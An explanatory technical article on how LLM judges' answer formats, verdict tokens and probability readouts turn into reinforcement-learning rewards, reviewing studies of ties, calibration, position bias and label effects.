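# How verdict tokens and answer formats shape the rewards given by LLM judges

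## How does a judge's answer become a reward?

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses another model's output. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, label training data and, increasingly, supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model called the policy writes responses, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. A short program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer. It can't do this for medical advice or a summary of a news article, so developers use a judge for those tasks.

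A judge writes text, but the training algorithm needs a number, so the designer chooses an answer format and a readout. The *answer format* is the set of verdicts the judge may give, such as Yes and No, A and B, or the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The *readout* is the rule that turns the judge's output into a number. The simplest readout uses the verdict as written. Others use the probabilities the judge computed just before writing the verdict, so they can give different scores to two responses that both got a "Yes" if "Yes" was only slightly more probable than "No" for one of them.

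### From prompt to verdict

NVIDIA's guide to NeMo Gym, its toolkit for reinforcement-learning environments, includes a small working example. It is meant to train a policy not to refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. For each response, a program inserts the request and the response into a fixed prompt with instructions for the judge to write an analysis and then one of two labels, COMPLIED or REFUSED, in double square brackets. The program searches the judge's text and uses the first label it finds. The reward is 1 for COMPLIED and 0 for REFUSED. If neither label appears, the reward is 0.5, so a response gets a higher reward when the judge's label is missing than when it is REFUSED.

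Behind the written label lies a calculation. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns every token $t$ in its vocabulary a real number $z_t$, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/\gamma)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\gamma)}$$

The notation follows *Generative Verifiers* (2024) by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues. A higher temperature $\gamma$ spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. NVIDIA's example uses this setting to keep the judge's output repeatable.

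The readout uses only the step at which the judge produces its *verdict token*. The prompt determines where that token appears in the output. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. The judge receives a conversation and one written requirement, called a *rubric criterion*, and returns a record with two fields, an explanation and a true-or-false verdict. In the first arrangement, the judge writes the explanation before the verdict. In the second, it writes the verdict first. In the third, the explanation is left empty, so the judge writes only the verdict. The paper also tests giving the judge all criteria in one call. The output then contains many verdict tokens, and the probability of each depends on the verdicts already written.

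A critique written before the verdict has the same kind of effect. If it ends by noting a missing dosage, little doubt remains about whether the response "states the dosage". *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o scored single responses from the RewardBench benchmark, its score distribution had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without prior reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The narrower distribution provides less information to a readout that depends on probabilities.

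### Answer formats

With Yes/No or True/False, the judge decides whether one claim about one response holds, and the designer usually scores the positive verdict 1 and the negative verdict 0. With a numeric scale, the judge rates how good the response is or how fully it meets a criterion. Zhang, Li and colleagues use 0 to 10 for partial satisfaction, and other designs use 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Letter grades work in much the same way, but the designer has to assign each grade a number. Placing B halfway between A and C, for example, assumes that the difference in quality between A and B equals the difference between B and C. All these formats work for *pointwise* judging, in which the judge scores one response alone.

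In *pairwise* judging the judge sees two responses and chooses between them, typically with the labels A and B. Some prompts allow finer answers: *PopAlign* (2024) used five, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". Because many judges favour whichever response comes first (or second), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran every comparison twice with the order reversed and averaged the results:

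$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{first wins} \mid y_1, y_2) + P(\text{second wins} \mid y_2, y_1)\right]$$

A response that scores 0.7 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second gets an average of 0.6. To use this average as a reward, the designer must also choose an opponent, such as another response to the same prompt.

### Readouts

Let $V$ be the set of permitted verdicts and $s(v)$ the score that the designer attaches to verdict $v$. Part of the judge's probability usually falls on tokens outside $V$, so most probability readouts first rescale:

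$$P(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)}$$

If a judge assigns probability 0.72 to Yes, 0.18 to No and 0.10 to everything else, normalizing over Yes and No gives verdict probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The table applies five readouts to this judge and to a second judge that assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the scores 3, 4 and 5.

| Readout | Formula for the reward | Scores 3, 4, 5 | Yes/No |
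|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled verdict | $s(v)$, with $v$ drawn from $P$ | 3, 4 or 5 | 1 (four times in five) or 0 |
| Greedy verdict | $s(v^*)$, where $v^*$ has the largest $P(v)$ | 4 | 1 |
| Verdict probability | $P(v)$ for one chosen verdict | 0.4 for "5" | 0.8 for "Yes" |
| Expected score | $\sum_{v} s(v)\,P(v)$ | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Logit difference | $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$ | does not apply | 1.39 |

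Sampled verdicts match the expected score on average, but they are noisy. For the 3-4-5 judge, a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.64, and the mean of 20 draws has a standard deviation of 0.14. Using the expected score removes this noise with a single call, as long as no freshly sampled critique precedes the verdict, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities. If Yes is worth 1 and No is worth 0, the expected score is P(Yes).

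The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of Yes to No. At temperature 1 it equals $z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$, because the two softmax denominators cancel. If Yes has probability 0.8 and No has 0.2, the odds are four to one and the logit difference is log 4, or about 1.39. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the other Yes/No readouts from the logit difference. A threshold at zero gives the greedy verdict, and the sigmoid function, $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, turns 1.39 back into 0.8. On a single criterion, the logit difference and the probability always rank responses in the same order, but only the logit difference is unbounded.

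Designers sometimes adjust these formulas. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide the logit difference by a constant $\tau$ before applying the sigmoid, and set any result below a threshold to zero. With $\tau = 2$, the judge above would give a reward of 0.67 instead of 0.8, and a threshold of 0.7 would reduce that to zero. *TOPReward* (2026) applies the idea to robots. A model that accepts video receives a recording and a statement that the robot completed its task, and the reward is the log-probability of the token "True". This reward is not compared with an opposing verdict or rescaled, so it also falls when probability moves to tokens unrelated to failure.

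### Where the probability readouts came from

The expected score began as a fix for two problems with an evaluation method. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT models rate summaries from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence. One digit, often 3, took most of the probability. The models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, addressed both problems. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 answers per item and used each score's frequency as its probability.

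On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, the weighting slightly raised the GPT-4 version's average Spearman correlation, from 0.502 to 0.514. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher unweighted tau to the many ties in the unweighted scores and do not consider the comparison fair. They proposed the score for evaluation and warned that a model trained on it might fit the judge's own criteria instead of the real ones.

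Lee and colleagues did use such a score for training. In their direct-RLAIF method, the judge rates a response from 1 to 10, and the expected score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, becomes the reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised starting model 74% of the time. They preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy trained with a separate reward model, which had learned from the preferences of a judge of the same size. Both comparisons are between whole training pipelines, so they don't isolate the effect of how the score is read from the judge's output. To label pairs for the separate reward model, Lee and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2", much as Anthropic's Constitutional AI had earlier used probabilities for "A" and "B".

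The Yes-token score comes from work on checking mathematics. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used P(Yes), without rescaling, as the score. A second version writes a critique first and averages P(Yes) over 32 sampled critiques. One test problem priced two streaming services at $10 a month *each*, and the solution missed the word "each". A conventional verifier, trained to output a correctness score directly, gave that solution 0.999, while the critique-writing verifier gave it 0.0015. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, picking the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 93.4%. That gain came from selecting among finished answers, but Shen and colleagues later used a Yes/No score of this kind inside the training loop.

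### From criterion verdicts to a rubric reward

For open-ended tasks, designers often split the judgment into a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to use one. In implicit aggregation the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single overall score. In explicit aggregation the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard form:

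$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is its weight, and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dosage and 2 for side effects, and takes away 4 for recommending a dangerous combination. A response that names the drug and its side effects earns 7/10. If it also recommends the combination, it earns 3/10.

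Because the criteria are summed, meeting some can make up for missing others. A response that names only the drug scores 0.5, and so does one that gets the drug wrong but covers dosage and side effects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 14 in this example. An empty response then scores 4/14, or about 0.29, compared with 0 under the standard formula.

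The value of $s_i$ can be read from the judge's output in different ways. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of sampling True or False from the judge and awarding the criterion's weight if the answer is True. Using P(Yes) instead gives the average that sampled verdicts would reach over many calls, provided the clip has no effect. Fan and colleagues also average the logit differences themselves, which removes the cap on what a single criterion can contribute.

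### From rewards to policy updates

The rubric studies above train with GRPO, group relative policy optimization, or a variant of it. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

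The formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes $\delta$, a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models, gives the formula without it. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of a group of eight in which six responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.675, and the advantages come to about 0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. Two responses with equal rewards form a *tie*, and here 15 of the 28 possible pairs tie, yet the group still teaches the policy something. Had all eight earned 0.8, every numerator would be zero, every advantage would be zero, and the judge's work on that prompt would produce no update. (The usual loss also contains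 a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, and that term can still move the policy.)

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages essentially unchanged, so a 0–10 scale is no better than a 0–1 scale merely because its numbers are larger. The division can also magnify small gaps. In a group of two, rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 produce advantages of about −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 would. A tiny difference between two verdict probabilities, whether it reflects quality or noise, can therefore produce as strong a training signal as a large one.

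Four responses to one prompt, with P(Yes) at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, show how much the readout alone can change:

| Readout | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy verdict | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sampled verdict (one possible draw) | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Verdict probability | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Logit difference | 2.20, 1.39, 0.85, 0.41 | 1.48, 0.27, −0.54, −1.20 |

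The greedy readout discards the group. Sampling also discards it about 30% of the time, when all four draws are Yes, and in the example shown it penalizes the second-best response. The methods in the last two rows always produce an update, but those updates help only if the judge's probabilities track response quality.

### Measuring whether the numbers deserve trust

Three standard measures test this. *Expected calibration error* groups judgments into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the mean stated probability and the share of claims that were true, and averages these gaps, weighted by bin size. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so a Yes at 0.8 scores 0.04 when the claim is true and 0.64 when it is false. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic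 curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half.

The first two apply to probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so on a single criterion it is the same for P(Yes) and for the logit difference. GRPO also depends heavily on order, but only within the group of responses to one prompt. A judge can reach a high AUROC over a whole dataset by telling easy prompts from hard ones, and still fail to separate the eight responses the policy wrote for one prompt.

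## Do Yes/No, numeric and comparative formats rank the same answers differently?

Yes/No, numeric and comparative formats do rank the same answers differently, and ties account for much of the difference. A judge that can only accept or reject gives many responses the same score. A 0–100 scale separates more of them, though into far fewer than 101 levels. Studies of answer formats measure different properties, and a format can do well on one and badly on another, so whether the finer ranking is also better depends on the property. *Agreement* is how closely a judge's scores match those of people or of a trusted reference model. *Resolution* is how many levels of quality the scores separate. *Consistency* is how compatible the same judge's verdicts remain when the scale changes, the responses swap places, or a comparison replaces a rating.

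### How many levels a judge actually uses

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compared five answer formats while holding everything else fixed. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several models' responses to each prompt. The judges used greedy decoding and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Three formats were pointwise: ACCEPT or REJECT, a 1–5 rating, and a 0–100 score. In the *anchored* format, the judge compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. In the *tournament* format, it compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's score was its average win probability.

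The table gives the range across the three judges. Tie probability is the chance that two responses drawn from the whole pool have the same score. The last column shows how often the judge's top response to a prompt was also a top response by UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores. A random choice would match 36% of the time.

| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
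|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/Reject | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 0.26–0.37 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 0.04–0.07 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The effective number of levels corrects for scores that a judge could use but rarely does. If $p_i$ is the share of responses that receive score $i$, then

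$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the tie probability. A judge that splits its verdicts evenly between two scores has two effective levels, while a judge that gives one score to 90% of responses and another to 10% has 1.2. A related measure based on Shannon entropy gives more weight to rare scores and yields 9.1 to 12.4 levels for the 0–100 scale. Across the two measures, the 0–100 scale is equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels. This is two or three times as many as the 1–5 scale has, although the 0–100 scale offers twenty times as many values.

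Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores because it mostly gave round numbers. Multiples of five made up 99.6% of DeepSeek's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 74.7% of Nemotron's, and four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's verdicts. Nemotron gave the fewest round numbers but agreed least with GPT-4, so an unusual score like 83 isn't evidence of a finer judgment.

The format explained 97% of the variation in tie probability across the fifteen combinations of format and judge, and the choice of judge explained 0.4%. This is partly arithmetic, because the tie probability can't fall below 0.5 when there are only two possible verdicts. Agreement with GPT-4 depended much more on the judge, mainly because Nemotron did worse than the other two in every format.

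Tied top scores matter most for a program that keeps the best response to each prompt. With Accept/Reject verdicts, such a program picks at random among the top-scoring responses for more than three-quarters of prompts. Ties at the top affect GRPO less, because the tied responses still get higher rewards than the responses below them.

### Why tau-b favours coarse verdicts

Researchers often compare a judge's ranking with a reference ranking using Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of responses. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Let $n_0$ be the number of all pairs, $n_1$ the number the judge ties and $n_2$ the number the reference ties. The two common versions differ only in the denominator:

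$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n_0} \qquad\qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

Gondara and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, and a binary judge accepts *a* and *b* and rejects *c*. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so $\tau_a = 2/3$, or about 0.67. Tau-b also reduces the denominator because of the tie, which gives $2/\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, or about 0.82. A program that must select the best response has to choose between *a* and *b* at random. The resulting ranking scores 1 if it puts *a* first and 1/3 if it puts *b* first, since one pair is then wrong. The average is 2/3, the same as tau-a.

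On the real data, tau-b and tau-a rank the formats in opposite orders. For DeepSeek, tau-b was 0.55 for Accept/Reject, 0.53 for 1–5 and 0.52 for 0–100, while tau-a was 0.22, 0.34 and 0.38. A designer who chose a format by tau-b would pick Accept/Reject, which produces the most ties and so leaves the most pairs of answers to be ordered by chance. Liu and colleagues suspected that the same effect caused the fall in G-EVAL's Kendall correlation.

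Hedged verdicts can distort a ranking of judges in a similar way. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on other models' use of software tools, allows verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1. When each 0.5 was converted to whichever of 0 or 1 was correct, the new ranking of judges had almost no correlation with the old one (Spearman 0.03). Judges that frequently hedged gained the most from this conversion. GPT-5.4, which gave 0.5 in 28% of cases, rose by 11.9 percentage points. The change in ranking therefore mostly reflects the conversion rule, and it concerns the order of judges, not of responses.

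### Comparisons add a preference for a position

The tournament produced the fewest ties of the five formats, yet its top choices matched GPT-4's less often than those from the 0–100 scale. Position bias is at least part of the reason. To measure it, Gondara and colleagues ran 500 anchored comparisons per judge in both orders, with verdicts scored from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). If $q$ is the judge's preference for the candidate response and $b$ its preference for slot A, then

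$$v_{\text{forward}} = q + b \qquad\qquad v_{\text{reverse}} = -q + b$$

and $b$ is half the sum of the two verdicts. A judge that answers "A slightly better" both times has $q = 0$ and $b = 1$, so its verdict reflects only the position. (A swap changes a response's position and its letter together, so $b$ also includes any pull from the letter itself.)

Position bias favored slot B for DeepSeek and Qwen, averaging −0.33, and slot A for Nemotron, averaging +0.89. Some comparisons set a response against an exact copy of itself, where a tie is the only sensible verdict. Qwen called a tie in 99.6% of these, DeepSeek in 95.8% and Nemotron in only 42.3%. After correction for position, Nemotron's preferences correlated only weakly with the gap in GPT-4 scores (0.10, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek).

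The tournament made this worse because it ran each pair only once, with the earlier-listed response always in slot A. In prompts with four responses, Nemotron's winner was the first-listed response 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek's was the last-listed 44.6% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be 25%. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels $b$ but doubles the number of calls.

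### Different selections, similar models

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether the format changes what a model learns. For each format, they used DeepSeek's scores to choose the best response to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring 10%, 25% or 50% of these. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on the selected responses, using supervised training without reinforcement learning. They trained 66 models in total, with three random seeds per condition, including baselines trained on random, longest or all responses. The models then answered 300 new prompts, and four other judges compared their answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset.

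The formats selected very different training data. The average overlap between two formats' selections, measured as shared examples divided by all examples in either, was 0.02 at the 10% level, 0.06 at 25% and 0.15 at 50%. Two random selections of the same kind would overlap by about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07, so the actual overlap was only about twice the chance level. Even so, the resulting models performed alike, and no format beat another under more than one of the four evaluating judges. Selected data often beat random data. At the 50% level, for example, the 1–5 format raised the win rate by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the evaluating judge.

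That result doesn't rule out a real difference. With 300 prompts and three seeds, the researchers could reliably detect only win-rate gaps of at least about 0.03 to 0.05, and their confidence intervals exclude only gaps larger than 0.064 to 0.113. Accept/Reject came out below 1–5 in all twelve combinations of judge and selection level, and below 0–100 in eleven. The combinations aren't independent, because the four judges assessed the same models, but the pattern is consistent with a small disadvantage for binary verdicts. The researchers recommend a 1–5 or 0–100 scale, which the tie figures support more strongly than the results from the trained models do.

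### Agreement with people on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

That study used GPT-4's scores in place of human ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from people. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges each scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale. For example, the MT-Bench prompt allowed one decimal place, which gives even the 0–5 scale 51 possible scores. The experiment therefore varies the range of the numbers far more than the number of levels, so its results don't contradict the finding that 0–100 separates more responses than whole numbers from 1 to 5.

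The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which reaches 1 only if two raters give every item the same score. Over all 150 items, the ICC between the average human score and the average judge score was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The results by benchmark were less uniform:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
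| ToxiGen (toxicity) | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale does best overall because it leads on four benchmarks and loses narrowly on the other two. It trails 0–100 by 0.023 on STS-B, while its lead on TruthfulQA is 0.089. The 0–100 scale also has the smallest average error on SummEval, so the best scale can depend on the measure as well as the task. With only 25 items per benchmark, gaps of a few hundredths could easily be chance. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On 0–5, the intraclass correlation (ICC) with human ratings was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral-7B, whose best scale was 0–100.

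A constant offset between the judge's scores and human scores also lowers the ICC, though it would have no effect on training under GRPO. If people score five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order is perfect but the ICC is 0.83. A scale with a higher ICC may therefore give a better reward, or it may only bring the judge's average closer to the human one.

### The same judge on different scales

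Li and colleagues also measured how consistently each judge scored the same items across the three scales, after converting all scores to a common range. The average ICC was 0.958 on MoralChoice and 0.949 on ToxiGen but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.479. The choice of scale therefore affected open-ended quality judgments more than judgments on narrower questions.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on thirteen numeric ranges, some deliberately odd, then converted the scores to a 0–100 range. After conversion, 14.2% of scores on the other ranges differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Again the effect was larger for tasks such as writing and instruction following than for problems with a checkable answer.

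The worst cases come from the judge's use of familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of evaluations, apparently as a high mark, but this converts to only 80 out of 100. After conversion, more than four in five scores on this scale differed by over 10 points from those on a 0–100 scale. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent response largely fixed the problem on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, where the share of scores more than 10 points away from those on a 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. It helped less on the open-ended Arena-Hard prompts, where the share fell from 97.1% to 71.6%. These figures measure changes in scores, some of which would not change the ranking of responses.

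### Do judges avoid the ends of the scale?

Human raters often avoid extreme scores, a habit known as central tendency, and some LLM judges do too. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, using a rubric that describes each score from 0 to 5. The test set had about 100 drawings at each score, so extreme scores were not rare. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that human scorers had rated 5, and it gave most of the rest a 4. It also gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had rated 0.

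GPT-5 also lost some of the drawings' order, which compression alone would have preserved. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings rated 4 and to 22 of those rated 5, so its top score didn't separate the two groups. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on the 5s to 52%, but on the 0s only from 35% to 41%. Scored examples also helped in *MADRAG* (2026), a study of essay marking. A single judge without examples missed the lowest and highest human marks by more than 1.5 points on average, compared with about 1.0 for a system that retrieved marked essays and had several models debate the score.

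The habit isn't universal. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score on a 0–5 scale in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. It was scoring its own answers, many of them to problems it could solve, so a large share of high scores is plausible. But the good responses in a training group still tie if the judge gives them all a 5, just as they would if it gave them all a 4.

### Ratings that contradict comparisons

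If a judge rates one response 4 and another 3, it should prefer the first when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Ratings on a five-point scale conflicted with comparisons for 23% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 28% with GPT-4o and 37% with Llama-3.2-3B.

This count includes every pair that is tied in one format but not in the other. If two responses both score 4 and the judge prefers one of them in a direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict. Direct comparisons can also end in ties, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the responses. A finer scale lowers the conflict rate partly by removing ties, and the rate fell as the scale went from 5 to 10 to 100 points.

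Ties account for most, but not all, of the disagreement between formats in an older study. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected 1–7 ratings and pairwise choices from GPT-3.5 for 42,000 pairs, and from people for 500. The ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 59% of the human ones. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format, and the preference reversed in only 9% of all GPT-3.5's pairs and 14% of the human ones. But GPT-3.5 expressed a strict preference in both formats for only 23% of pairs, and in well over a third of those the two preferences were opposite.

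The human annotators' explanations suggest that one reason the formats disagree is that seeing responses side by side can draw attention to different qualities. In one case, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the responses separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The two formats may therefore measure slightly different things even when nobody makes a mistake.

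Comparisons can also conflict with each other. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no way to rank the three. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures this incoherence as the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed. For the cycle above, the number is one. Wang, Song and colleagues instead counted the groups of responses with at least one conflict. With GPT-4o as the judge, 24% of groups of five had one. Most conflicts involved ties, such as A equal to B and B equal to C but A better than C. That pattern isn't necessarily an error, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Pointwise scores can't form cycles, because numbers always have an order, so a pointwise format passes this test even if its scores are poor.

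### Ties in written verdicts

The tie figures above come from the judge's written verdicts. Gondara and colleagues note that expected scores would make Accept/Reject and 1–5 verdicts effectively continuous, so their results describe each format combined with greedy decoding, not the format alone. *TrustJudge*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, gives some idea of the difference. For Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the written rating with an expected score on the same five-point scale cut conflicts with the judge's own comparisons from 23.3% to 17.1%. An expected score on a 100-point scale still left 14.9%. For the comparisons, they added the probabilities of each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both orders and chose the outcome with the largest total, which reduced GPT-4o's violations in groups of five from 24% to 6%.

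## Do the labels themselves push the verdict?

The labels do affect the verdict. A judge may favour the digit 5, the letter B, the option listed last or the word "No", regardless of what the response contains. We call such a preference a *lean*. Expected scores remove ties but not leans, because the labels shift the probabilities used to compute the average. Different models have different leans, so no set of labels is neutral for all of them.

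### Digits, letters and Roman numerals

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judges a rubric describing each score, then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. The baseline listed the scores as digits from 1 to 5. The variants reversed or shuffled the list, replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked as worth 5 points. The table shows the percentage of scores that differed from the baseline. Each range covers four datasets, or two for the reference answer.

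| Judge | Reversed list | Shuffled list | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20–24 | 19–28 | 18–20 | 16–23 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22–28 | 31–39 | 18–26 | 18–25 | 39–45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26–34 | 26–33 | 24–29 | 28–52 | 38–45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32–46 | 34–37 | 28–37 | 31–40 | 36–41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26–33 | 23–33 | 24–27 | 17–23 | 35–49 |

Most of these changes were of one point, and some would probably have happened without any change to the prompt. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts twice at temperature 0 in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, their seven judges changed between 2% and 36% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark.

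Li, Dou and colleagues recommend clear but unconventional formats, such as letters, Roman numerals or a descending list. Their accuracy results support this only for some judges. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the reference scores on all four datasets, though by 0.021 at most, and letters raised DeepSeek-V3's on all four. For Qwen3-8B, both formats lowered the correlation on every dataset. Across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, letters raised the correlation in 7 and Roman numerals in 8, so a designer should test the labels on the judge in use.

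The reference answer changes more than a label because it shows the judge what a good response looks like. It usually changed the most scores and gave some of the best agreement with human ratings, but references marked with a score from 1 to 4 pulled several judges' scores towards that number.

A list of described scores works much like a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On the SummEval summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of these positions close to 20% of the time.

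### When 1 means excellent

Kim and colleagues kept every quality description but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They then converted the reversed score $s$ back to the usual direction:

$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s$$

A judge that ignored the definitions and always gave good work a high number would match its original score only when it gave a 3. On SummEval with the reversed rubric, GPT-4o-mini matched its original score 65% of the time and GPT-5.4 82% of the time, so both mostly followed the reversed definitions. When the original rubric was run a second time, they matched 90% and 86% of the time. Reversal lowered agreement by 25 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

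Agreement did not rise under reversal in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it fell by more than 2 points in 30 of them, even though the judges wrote out their reasoning before the score. For six of the seven judges, agreement fell least when they rated factual consistency, which they could check against a source text.

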